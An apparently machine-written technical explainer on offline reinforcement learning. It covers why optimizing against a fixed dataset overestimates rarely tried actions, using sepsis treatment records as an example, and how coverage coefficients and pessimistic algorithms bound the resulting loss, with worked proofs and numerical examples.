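# Data coverage and the safety of conservative optimization from fixed datasets

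## Why is it risky to optimize against a fixed dataset?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an algorithm to make decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, with no new trials. It suits problems where trial and error would be dangerous, slow or unethical. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of medicine, where hospitals already hold patients' treatment histories and it would be unacceptable to let a partly trained program practise on new patients. Training in simulation is often impractical too. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that accurate simulators of patients, students or customers are hard to build.

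A fixed dataset has gaps that the algorithm cannot fill. When it searches for the best action, it tends to choose options that look good only because the data contain too few examples to show otherwise. Conservative, or pessimistic, methods try to prevent this by lowering the estimated value of options with little evidence. How well they work depends on coverage, meaning how often the data contain the situations and actions that the new decision rule would produce. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, states that "[s]afety depends on dataset coverage."

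### Sepsis treatment as a decision problem

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients who had sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the organs. They divided each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, doctors decided how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers sorted the doses of each treatment into five levels, which makes 25 possible choices per step.

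This example can be used to define the field's basic terms. The *situation* (most papers say "state") is the patient's recorded data at that moment, here 47 items such as vital signs and laboratory results. An *action* is one of the 25 choices. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens. Here it is zero until the last step, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *return* is the sum of one patient's rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, J(π), which is the average return over the patients the policy would treat.

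With γ = 0.95 and 13 steps in an average stay, survival gives a return of about 51 and death about −51. Since 21% of these patients died, the doctors' treatment had an expected return of about 30. No policy could get much above 51 without shortening the stays.

The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the dataset, here the doctors' practice. Every policy has an *occupancy*, the distribution of situations and actions that arise under it. Jiang and Xie write it as d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a). This is the probability that the patient is in situation s and receives action a at step t, averaged over the steps with more weight on the early ones. A patient who gets less fluid at noon is in a different condition by four o'clock, so a new policy changes the situations that arise as well as the actions taken in them. The expected return of a new policy depends on that policy's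 own occupancy, but the records follow the occupancy of the behaviour policy.

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. Developers often fine-tune one on a stored set of human judgements about responses. This is called preference training, and the stored judgements are a fixed dataset, like the hospital's records.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

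Suppose a hospital has unbiased estimates of the value of three treatments that are equally good. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision maker who picks the highest estimate should still expect disappointment, because this choice favours estimates that are too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the paper's figures for normally distributed errors. With three equally good options, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten, by 1.54.

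Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the average overestimate of the chosen option cannot be negative. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. The estimate of c is at least as high as the estimate of b, because c was chosen for having the highest estimate. The true value of c is at most that of b. So the overestimate of c is at least as large as the overestimate of b, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and which option is b does not depend on them.

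The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original article suggested. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart.

Estimates have larger errors where there are fewer data, so rarely tried actions are the most likely to be chosen because their value was overestimated. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) give an extreme example in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. Each of 1,000 actions pays either 1 or 0. The first pays out 99% of the time and has 10,000 trials in the dataset. The others each pay out 1% of the time and have one trial each. About ten of these 999 poor actions will have paid out on their only trial, giving them a perfect average of 1, while the good action will have an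 average close to 0.99. An algorithm that picks the highest average will therefore almost always pick a poor action, even though the dataset contains very strong evidence for the good one.

Buckman and colleagues also prove a general bound. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its estimate. Let x\* be the truly best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

f(x\*) − f(x̂) ≤ minₓ { [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + maxₓ [f̂(x) − f(x)].

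The minimum is small as long as at least one good option has an estimate that is not much too low, but the maximum is small only if no option has an estimate that is much too high. Underestimates are therefore less harmful than overestimates, and one large overestimate is enough to cause a bad choice. In the thousand-action case, the maximum is 0.99, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.98 loss.

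Buckman and colleagues argue that decisions made in sequence create a problem like the one with a thousand options and one trial each. The options are whole policies, whose number grows exponentially with the number of situations, so no realistic dataset can contain good evidence about most of them. They add that most policies are bad, so a policy selected by mistake will probably be bad too. This is an informal argument about typical problems, and there are exceptions. Levine and colleagues describe a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts with an ordinary algorithm, although further practice still improved it considerably. The naive approach can work when the dataset is large and varied. Hospital records are seldom varied in that way, because doctors have similar training and follow similar guidelines.

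### Why the mistake persists

In sequential problems, selection happens over and over. A common family of algorithms, Q-learning, estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s by repeating the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the situation that follows. The update contains a maximum over all possible next actions, including those that no doctor ever took in s′. If one of these has an inflated estimate, the inflation passes back to every earlier action that leads to s′, and from there to the step before.

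An algorithm that can act can correct this error by trying the overrated action, observing the poor result and lowering its estimate. Its excess optimism is even somewhat useful, because it leads the algorithm to try new actions. Without new data, it cannot make this correction. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) isolated the difference by training two copies of the same algorithm on the same stream of data from a simulated hopping robot. One copy controlled the robot and so produced the data, while the other only learned from them. The passive copy did markedly worse in every trial. When trained instead on a million steps of expert behaviour, the algorithm soon drifted to actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

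Later work has proposed many solutions, but the explanation of the problem has not changed. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still attributes gross overestimation to taking the maximum over actions missing from the data, and adds that the usual techniques for stabilising online learning reduce it only slightly. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that standard algorithms trained on logged data can fail catastrophically.

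Policies learned from the sepsis records made this mistake. Gottesman and colleagues found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the estimate for aggressive treatment was low and based on many cases, while the estimate for withholding treatment was based on almost none. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) relays a similar explanation from Jeter and colleagues: the common treatments of severely ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rarer ones can have high but noisy estimates. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) observe in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that the algorithm cannot learn that leaving these patients untreated is worse, because the records contain no such cases. An online learner would have learned this by withholding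 treatment, and patients would have died as a result.

Estimating the new policy's value from the same records can miss the error before deployment. The usual method is to fit a model that predicts outcomes and apply it to the new policy. Gottesman and colleagues got an expected return of about 70 this way for their learned sepsis policy. Saving every patient would give a return of only about 51, so the model in effect predicted zero deaths and stays of about half the usual length.

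Most inflated estimates are high but still plausible, so they are hard to recognize. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. Standard model-based evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 papers with such evaluations that they collected from the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on this method. Using separate halves of the data for learning and evaluation did not solve the problem, because models fitted to each half can be systematically wrong in the same direction where data are scarce. These results do not prove that the real refugee programmes bring no benefit. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the team behind one of the programmes produced new estimates that do not depend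 on such a model, and these did establish gains.

### The conservative remedy

If overestimates cause the harm, the obvious remedy is to lower the estimates that could be badly inflated. A conservative algorithm subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each option, with larger penalties where the data leave more uncertainty, and then picks the option with the highest result. One way to do this is to replace each estimate with a lower confidence bound, a value that the true one very probably exceeds. In the thousand-action case, the good action has a bound of roughly 0.97 because 10,000 trials make its estimate precise. A single success is very weak evidence, so the bounds of the lucky actions fall to zero and the algorithm picks the good action.

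The penalty has to differ between options. Buckman and colleagues note that subtracting the same large constant from every estimate would leave the ranking, and so the choice, unchanged. Many practical methods do not measure uncertainty and instead penalise distance from the behaviour policy, on the reasoning that the records contain information about what the doctors often did. This is cruder, and it restricts the algorithm even where the data would justify a departure. Taken to the limit, it becomes imitation, which cannot be expected to improve on the doctors. Under any form of conservatism, a better treatment that doctors rarely tried will get a low score along with the bad ones.

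### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers use "safe" in different senses when describing such methods. In theoretical work, it usually means that the learned policy is nearly as good as the best policy the data cover. Jiang and Xie show that a pessimistic algorithm can learn a policy nearly as good as any well-covered one, even when the best possible policy is not well covered. If the records contain enough cases of one good sepsis treatment, the learned policy should do almost as well as that treatment, however little the records contain about the alternatives.

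A hospital might ask only that the learned policy be no worse than the behaviour policy, which is the doctors' current practice, so that switching does not increase deaths overall. This is closely related to asking that the learned policy be nearly as good as any policy the records cover, because the doctors' records always cover their own practice. But "nearly as good" allows some error, and with few data the error can be large enough that the learned policy is worse than current practice.

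In ordinary speech, and in much of the debate about dangerous technology, safety means a low probability of rare serious harm. Buckman and colleagues distinguish this from their own results, which give guarantees about expected return. The field of safe reinforcement learning instead seeks guarantees that bad behaviour will not occur, or will stay below a set level. A policy might treat 10,000 patients, prevent 200 deaths, and kill 20 other patients who have an unusual reaction to the drug and would have lived under their doctors' usual treatment. Its expected return is higher than the doctors', and it may match the best policy that the data cover, even though it kills one patient in 500.

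Both comparisons of expected return measure quality by the reward in the data, so they also miss whatever that reward leaves out. Riachi and colleagues note that a reward for survival alone cannot express secondary aims such as a shorter stay or a lower cost of treatment. It also gives the same +100 for a patient who leaves hospital with ruined kidneys as for one who recovers fully.

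## How is coverage measured?

A coverage coefficient compares how often a policy would produce each situation and action with how often the data contain them. Write μ(s, a) for the probability that a record in the dataset shows action a in situation s. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the coefficient C^π of a policy π as the smallest number for which

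d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C^π for every s and a,

where d^π is the policy's occupancy. C^π is therefore the maximum density ratio between the policy and the data. Suppose that 2% of the steps in a hospital's records show a very ill patient receiving no vasopressor, and that such steps would make up 10% of the total under a new policy. The ratio for them is 5, so C^π is at least 5. The coefficient cannot fall below 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. It equals 1 only when the policy reproduces the data exactly, and it is infinite if the policy does something that has zero probability in the data.

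With one situation and one decision, an action's coefficient is 1 divided by its share of the data. In the earlier thousand-action example, the good action makes up 10,000 of the 10,999 records, so its coefficient is about 1.1. Each poor action has a single record, so its coefficient is 10,999.

### One policy or all of them

*Single-policy coverage* means that the coefficient is small for the comparator policy, the policy against which researchers measure the learned policy's loss. *All-policy coverage* means that the maximum of C^π is small over every policy the algorithm might choose. The thousand-action dataset has excellent single-policy coverage of the good action, with a coefficient of 1.1, but very poor all-policy coverage, with a maximum of 10,999.

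An algorithm that picks the highest estimate needs all-policy coverage. Its loss depends on how well the data cover the policy it chooses, and because we can't know in advance which policy that will be, Jiang and Xie must assume the worst case in their bound. Single-policy coverage is not enough for such an algorithm. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for any dataset of at least 500 records, there is a problem in which the best action has a coefficient of at most 1.1 and picking the highest average still loses almost 0.3 in expectation, with rewards between 0 and 1.

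All-policy coverage is too strict, though, as a description of which problems are hard. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions in which the behaviour policy nearly always takes the good one. Finding a good policy from these data should be easy, but the coefficient in the usual theorems must be large enough to cover the policy that takes the bad, rarely tried action.

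### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

A weaker condition, *support*, requires that every situation and action the policy would produce has a non-zero probability in the data. This is enough to evaluate the policy with unlimited records, but it guarantees very little with a limited number. Suppose an action has a probability of one in a million under the behaviour policy and the new policy always takes it. The support condition holds, but the density ratio is a million, and a dataset of 10,000 records has a 99% chance of containing no example of the action.

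Nearly any fine-tuned language model meets the support condition. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the reference policy, the model before preference training, gives every response a non-zero probability. This is realistic, since such models normally give even absurd responses some tiny probability. Therefore, only the size of the ratio can distinguish a well-covered model from a badly covered one.

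### Covering whole trajectories

The most direct way to evaluate a new policy from old records is *importance sampling*, which reweights the records to resemble what the new policy would have produced. If doctors gave a treatment to one patient in five and the new policy would give it to everyone, each treated patient counts five times and the others count for nothing. When a patient receives several treatments in sequence, the weight of the whole trajectory is a product with one ratio per step:

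w = [π(a₀|s₀) / π_D(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / π_D(a₁|s₁)] × …

Here π_D is the behaviour policy. The probability that a patient improves or worsens after a given treatment is the same under both policies, so it cancels out and the method does not require a model of the disease. The average of w times the return is an unbiased estimate of J(π), as long as the ratios are finite.

The weight over a trajectory is the product of the ratios at each step, so if a single ratio can be as large as C_A, the weight over H steps can reach (C_A)^H. Jiang and Xie derive an error bound proportional to √((C_A)^H / n), where n is the number of trajectories. To keep the bound constant, n must grow exponentially with the number of steps, unless C_A is very close to 1. If C_A is 1.05, the weight can reach only about 2.7 over 20 steps, but a policy under that limit can differ only slightly from current practice.

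Jiang and Xie illustrate the problem with a 20-step process that has one situation, which always repeats, and two actions, A and B. The behaviour policy chooses between A and B with equal probability, and the new policy always takes A. Each step contributes a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 if the recorded action is A, and 0 if it is B. A trajectory of twenty As therefore has a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and every other trajectory has a weight of zero. A dataset of 1,000 trajectories has about one chance in a thousand of including a trajectory of twenty As, so importance sampling usually gives an estimate of zero. If one does appear, the estimate is about a thousand times too high.

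Yet those 1,000 trajectories contain about 10,000 uses of action A, which is plenty for learning A's reward. The coefficient C^π reflects this by staying at 2 however long the process runs, because A makes up all of the new policy's occupancy and half of the data's.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gave the exponential growth in variance with trajectory length its usual name, the "curse of horizon", and proposed weighting single steps instead of whole trajectories. In one example, the situations form a circle, and the behaviour policy mostly moves clockwise while the new policy mostly moves anticlockwise. Their long trajectories look completely different, but by symmetry both policies visit every point equally often, so the weight for each step is just the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of taking the current action.

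*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that the ratio for a situation and action at a given step equals the average weight of all the trajectories that arrive there. In the example with two actions, the weights from earlier steps are mostly zero and occasionally very large, but they average 1, which leaves the factor of 2 from the present step. This averaging usually reduces variance a great deal over long horizons, but it can increase variance over short ones. In one of the paper's two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with whole-trajectory weights and 0.32 with step weights.

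Averaging over histories is valid only if the recorded situation contains everything about the past that affects the future. If a hospital's records omit damage done by earlier treatment, two patients can look identical but have different prospects, and pooling them gives a biased estimate. Importance sampling over whole trajectories does not need this assumption, but few medical datasets are large enough for it. An average stay in the sepsis records has 13 steps. If the doctors' choice matched a new policy's half the time at each step, only about one stay in 2¹³ = 8,192 would match throughout, or two or three of the 19,275 patients. The *effective sample size*, a measure of how many records contribute to the estimate, would come almost entirely from these few.

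### How an error on the data transfers to a new policy

A coverage coefficient is useful because it converts an error that researchers can control, the average error on the data, into a bound on the error under a different policy. Let ξ(s, a) be the error of some estimate for action a in situation s. The mean squared error under the new policy is

E_π[ξ²] = Σ d^π ξ² = Σ μ (d^π/μ) ξ² ≤ C^π Σ μ ξ² = C^π E_μ[ξ²],

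where each sum runs over all situations and actions. The inequality holds because no ratio exceeds C^π. If an estimate has a mean squared error of 1 on the data and C^π is 20, its mean squared error under the new policy is at most 20. It reaches 20 only if all of the error lies where the ratio is highest.

For decisions in sequence, the relevant ξ is the *Bellman error*. A value estimate f should be consistent from one step to the next: f(s, a) should equal the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of f at the next step, when the policy chooses the next action. The Bellman error is the amount by which it fails to. Let J_f(π) be the return that f predicts for the policy. Jiang and Xie show that the error of this prediction is exactly the average Bellman error under the policy's own occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. It follows that

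|J_f(π) − J(π)| = |E_π[ξ]| / (1 − γ) ≤ √(E_π[ξ²]) / (1 − γ) ≤ √(C^π E_μ[ξ²]) / (1 − γ).

The first inequality holds because the size of an average never exceeds the root of the average square, and the second is the transfer step. What remains is the mean squared error on the data, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the set of candidate value functions satisfies Bellman completeness, meaning that it is closed under the one-step update. Up to a constant, the final bound is

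V_max / (1 − γ) × √(C^π log(|F|/δ) / n),

where V_max is the largest possible return, |F| is the number of candidate functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

The square root appears because fitting a model controls squared errors, whereas the quantity of interest is an unsquared average. A coefficient of 100 therefore makes the bound ten times larger, and it takes 100 times as many records to compensate. A better method cannot remove this dependence in general. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, even with a single situation, every algorithm has a worst-case expected loss of at least the order of √(C/n) when the best action's coefficient C is at least 2.

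### Average ratios and divergences

One rare action can make the maximum ratio enormous even if the policy hardly ever takes it. The *average density ratio* is less sensitive:

E_π[d^π/μ] = Σ (d^π)² / μ.

Huang and colleagues use the average ratio as their coverage coefficient for language models, with the reference policy in place of μ. The average ratio is never larger than the maximum ratio, and it can replace C^π in the final bound above because, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (E_π[ξ])² is at most the average ratio times E_μ[ξ²].

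The *chi-squared divergence*, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, is Σ (d^π − μ)² / μ. Expanding the square shows that this equals the average density ratio minus 1. Penalizing chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes poor coverage, which is why Huang and colleagues use it in preference training. They define the divergence with an extra factor of one half, so in their notation the average ratio is one plus twice the divergence.

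Developers of language models more often use the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the density ratio:

KL = E_π[log(d^π/μ)].

The logarithm compresses large values, so a ratio of a million counts as only 13.8. To compare KL with the other measures, one can take its exponential. The result is never more than the average ratio, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the gap between them has no upper limit. Three cases show how far apart the measures can be:

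| New policy | Maximum ratio | Average ratio | Exponential of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes A for 20 steps; data choose A or B equally | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Takes A with probability 0.9 for 20 steps; same data | 127,482 | 19,810 | 1,574 |
| One decision: gives 1% probability to an action that has one chance in 100 million in the data, and otherwise follows the data | 1,000,000 | 10,001 | 1.14 |

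The ratios for the 20-step policies are those of whole trajectories. In the last case, the new policy can greatly increase the error of a reward estimate, even though the KL divergence of only 0.13 suggests that the policy has barely moved. Suppose the estimate is perfect except for an error of 100 on the rare action. Its mean squared error on the data is 0.0001, too small for any ordinary test to detect. Under the new policy, which takes that action 1% of the time, the average error is 1. The bound with the average ratio gives √(10,001 × 0.0001), also 1, so it is exact here. No similar bound is possible with KL alone, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and an arbitrarily large average ratio.

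*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) also gives a good argument for KL. It proves that importance sampling needs a sample of roughly the exponential of the KL divergence, as long as the logarithm of the ratio usually stays close to its average. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider variance a poor guide because it depends on the average ratio and can call for far more data than necessary. For the policy that takes A with probability 0.9, their rule suggests a sample size in the thousands, while variance suggests one in the tens of thousands.

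Their result concerns the accuracy of ordinary averages, which can be good even if the estimate misses a rare event completely. They prove a separate theorem for rare events, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates and refines it. Estimating the probability of a rare event to within a small fraction of its true value requires a sample size of roughly the exponential of a different KL divergence, which uses the new policy's distribution over only the cases where the event happens. If the event is the rare action in the table, this gives 100 million records, about as many as it takes to see the action once. KL can therefore be a reasonable measure of coverage for estimating a policy's average quality but a very bad one for estimating its risk of rare serious harm.

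### Coverage of features

All these ratios treat each pair of situation and action as unrelated to the others. If a model can generalise, the data need not contain the exact pairs that the policy produces. A linear model represents each pair as a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(s, a), and predicts its value as a weighted sum of those numbers. The data then have to cover the directions of the policy's feature vectors.

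Let Σ_D be the average of φφᵀ over the data, a matrix that records how much the features vary in each direction, and let Σ_π be the same average under the policy. Jiang and Xie give two coefficients that can replace C^π when the linear model satisfies Bellman completeness. One is the maximum over all directions u of uᵀΣ_π u / uᵀΣ_D u, which compares the spread of the policy's features with that of the data's. The other uses only the policy's average feature vector, φ̄:

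C_lin = φ̄ᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ φ̄.

*A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes C_lin as the tightest known coefficient for estimating a policy's return.

Suppose, for example, that half the patients in a dataset received 2 units of a drug and half received 4, and that the benefit is linear in the dose. The features are the number 1 and the dose. A policy that always gives 3 units has an infinite density ratio, because no patient received that dose, but its C_lin is 1, the best possible value. Under the linear assumption, interpolating between 2 and 4 is as good as having direct evidence. For a constant dose x, C_lin is 1 + (x − 3)², so a policy that always gives 6 units has a coefficient of 10. This is finite only because we assume the benefit is linear. If 6 units are toxic, that assumption is false, but the coefficient is still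 10.

Now suppose a policy gives half the patients nothing and the other half 6 units. The average dose is 3, so C_lin is again 1, while the coefficient based on spread is 9. If the estimated slope is too steep, the prediction is too high for patients on 6 units and too low by the same amount for those on none, so the errors cancel in the average. The hospital would have a precise estimate of the policy's average result but poor estimates for each group. Jiang and Xie make the general point that coverage of the average feature guarantees an accurate expected return, but not accurate values for particular situations.

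In *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill use a version of Σ_D that adds up the records instead of averaging them. The uncertainty in a direction then falls as relevant records accumulate, so a single number reflects both the amount of data and its coverage.

Some papers instead use the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D or of a related matrix, which measures how well the data cover the worst-covered direction. Amortila and colleagues object that the measure based on the related matrix changes if someone rescales the features, for instance by changing units, even though the data contain the same information. That measure also ignores where the process starts. They propose a coefficient that works even without Bellman completeness, as long as the true value function is linear in the features. It measures coverage in a simplified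 version of the environment, in which the features at one step predict those at the next. When completeness holds, it agrees with C_lin.

For methods that learn a model of the environment, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a similar refinement, a coefficient that compares candidate models' errors under the policy with their errors on the data. This coefficient is never larger than a density-ratio coefficient if the true model is among the candidates.

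### When no dataset can cover every policy

*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) shows that in some environments no method of collecting data can achieve all-policy coverage. One example is a tree that starts from one situation and splits at every step into |A| branches, one for each action. The branches never rejoin, so after H steps there are |A|^H end points, and each path from the root is a policy.

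In any dataset, the probabilities of these end points at the final step add up to 1, so at least one end point has a probability of 1/|A|^H or less. The policy that leads there reaches it with probability 1, so its density ratio at the final step is at least |A|^H. With two actions and 20 steps, this is 1,048,576, the same number as in the one-situation example. In that example, the number was a ratio for whole trajectories, and switching to a ratio for situations and actions reduced it to 2 for every policy. In the tree, the switch doesn't reduce the ratio, because each situation has only one history.

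Chen and Jiang prove that this is a real obstacle to learning, not just an unfortunate definition. Suppose every end point gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, except one that gives 1 with a slightly higher probability, ½ + ε. Finding it takes on the order of |A|^H / ε² trials, even for an algorithm that chooses its own experiments. With two actions (|A| = 2), 20 steps (H = 20) and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million trials. All-policy coverage is therefore partly an assumption about the environment. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (Xie and Jiang, 2020) makes this explicit in a strict version of the assumption, which directly limits the probability of moving to any next situation relative to how often that situation appears in the data.

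Coverage is easier in many environments than in the tree because different histories lead back to the same situations. Chen and Jiang consider a robot that sees camera images but whose position is one of a small number of hidden states. A suitable dataset can then cover every policy with a coefficient equal to the number of hidden states times the number of actions. With 50 positions and 4 actions, the coefficient is 200, however many images the camera can produce. The result guarantees only that such a dataset exists, and an archive collected for other purposes may be very different.

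Single-policy coverage is possible even in the tree. If a dataset always follows one path, the policy that takes that path has a coefficient of 1, and any policy whose path ends elsewhere has an infinite coefficient.

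## What does pessimism guarantee, and why?

A pessimistic algorithm can learn even from a dataset that follows a single path through the tree. The learned policy will be nearly as good as the one that takes that path, and that policy doesn't have to be identified in advance. The proof for a single decision takes three lines, and the proofs for sequences of decisions extend the same idea.

### The proof for a single decision

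Researchers call the problem of choosing one action from a list a *multi-armed bandit*. Let R(a) be the true average reward of action a, and R̂(a) its average in the data. Suppose each action has an error margin b(a), wide enough that R(a) lies between R̂(a) − b(a) and R̂(a) + b(a) for every action. Write R⁻(a) for the lower end of this range. A pessimistic algorithm picks the action â with the highest R⁻. For any comparator action c,

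R(c) − R(â) ≤ R(c) − R⁻(â)

≤ R(c) − R⁻(c)

≤ 2b(c).

The first line holds because the true reward of â is at least its lower bound. The second holds because â has the highest lower bound, so R⁻(â) is at least R⁻(c). The third holds because R(c) is at most R̂(c) + b(c), and R⁻(c) is R̂(c) − b(c).

The comparator's margin is the only one left in the final inequality. A poorly recorded action has a wide margin, which lowers its R⁻ and makes it less likely to be chosen. If it is chosen anyway, its true reward is at least as high as every other action's lower bound. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call the inequality folklore and note that the same logic, with the signs reversed, underlies the standard results for optimistic algorithms that learn by trial and error.

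For rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use the margin

b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where N(a) is the number of records of action a, |A| is the number of actions, and δ is the probability that at least one margin fails. The number of actions matters because the first line of the proof needs a valid margin for whichever action wins, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be. But it matters only through a logarithm. With δ at 1%, going from 101 actions to a million widens every margin by about 40%.

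An action with coverage coefficient C appears in about n/C of the n records. Substituting this count into the margin gives a loss of order √(C log(|A|/δ) / n), where C is only the comparator's coverage coefficient.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records of treatment A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and one record for each of 100 other treatments, which each succeed 30% of the time. About 30 of those 100 will have succeeded on their only trial. A greedy rule, which picks the treatment with the highest average, will choose one of these 30, as in the thousand-action example, and so lose 0.3 in success probability compared with treatment A.

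With δ at 1%, the margin is 0.022 for treatment A and 2.23 for each of the others. The lower bound is then about 0.578 for A and 1 − 2.23 = −1.23 for a lucky treatment. Pessimism chooses A, and the proof guarantees that the choice is at most 0.045 worse than A.

With a margin of 2.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, a single record has no effect on the choice. The pessimistic rule would select A even if all 10,000 patients had got worse, because A's lower bound would be −0.022, still higher than the alternative's. Given A's actual results, an alternative that succeeded in 90% of its trials would need about 50 records to overtake it.

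Now suppose that one of the 100 rare treatments succeeds 90% of the time. Pessimism still picks A and loses 0.3 compared with the best choice. The guarantee allows this because, with the 90% treatment as the comparator, 2b(c) is about 4.5, which is too large to restrict the loss. The guarantee relative to A is unchanged.

No other rule could have found the excellent treatment reliably, because its single success looks the same as the successes of about 30 poor treatments. The greedy rule, breaking ties at random, would pick it 3% of the time and achieve an average success rate of about 32%. So pessimism gives up very little here that another rule could have gained from the data. It would give up more if all 100 rare treatments were excellent, because the greedy rule would then succeed 90% of the time, while pessimism would still choose A and succeed 60% of the time.

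### Sequences of decisions: the worst consistent value function

For sequences of decisions, the three lines apply to whole policies. Each policy π gets a lower bound J⁻(π) on its expected return, and the algorithm chooses the policy with the highest bound. The bound is hard to compute. For a single decision, one can count the records of each action, but a policy's coverage coefficient C^π depends on its occupancy, which is unknown if nobody has ever followed the policy. Jiang and Xie note that this rules out the obvious approach of estimating each policy's return and subtracting an error bound that contains C^π.

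Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by never calculating the coefficient. Their algorithm starts with a set F of candidate value functions and a set Π of candidate policies. For each policy, it keeps every function in F that is consistent with the data, meaning that the function's Bellman error on the data is below a threshold. It then values the policy at the lowest return that any of the remaining functions predicts:

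J⁻(π) = min { J_f(π) : f in F, estimated Bellman error of f under π ≤ ε }.

The remaining functions form the *version space*. Similar patients respond differently to the same treatment, so even the true value function fails to match individual outcomes. To correct for this unavoidable error when estimating the Bellman error, the algorithm subtracts the error of the function in F that best predicts the same outcomes. The correction is reliable if F satisfies Bellman completeness.

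The threshold ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it is always large enough that the true value function very probably stays in the version space. J⁻(π) is then a valid lower bound, and the loss against a comparator policy π_c is at most J(π_c) − J⁻(π_c). The function that gives the minimum for π_c has a small Bellman error on the data, and the transfer step from the previous section limits its error under π_c. The result, up to a constant, is

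J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ V_max / (1 − γ) × √( C log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where π̂ is the learned policy and C is the coverage coefficient of π_c. An algorithm that simply picks the policy with the highest estimated return has the same bound with the largest coefficient of any policy in place of C.

The loss falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many records. It grows quickly with the length of the process, because V_max is itself proportional to 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 extends the effective horizon from 20 steps to 100, which makes the bound 25 times larger and requires 625 times as many records to compensate. The size of the function class matters only through its logarithm, which can still be large. A model with p parameters stored in 16 bits each has 2¹⁶ᵖ possible settings, whose logarithm is about 11p, so the number of records this bound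 requires grows in proportion to p.

The comparator does not have to be fully covered. Xie and colleagues also prove a version that splits its occupancy into a well-covered part and a remainder. The remainder adds to the loss only as far as the functions in the version space differ there. When γ is 0.95, a remainder of 1% can add up to 39% of V_max if the functions differ as much as possible, but it adds nothing if they agree because F allows reliable generalisation from the covered part. The algorithm does not need the split as an input, and the theorem holds for whichever split gives the best bound.

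Taken literally, the method requires a separate search of the version space for every policy in Π, which is impossible when Π is large. Xie and colleagues therefore propose a practical variant, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which alternates two steps. It first finds the function f that minimises the current policy's predicted return plus a multiple of the Bellman error. It then multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηf(s, a)), with a small η, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After many rounds, PSPI outputs a policy that picks one of the policies from all rounds at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end.

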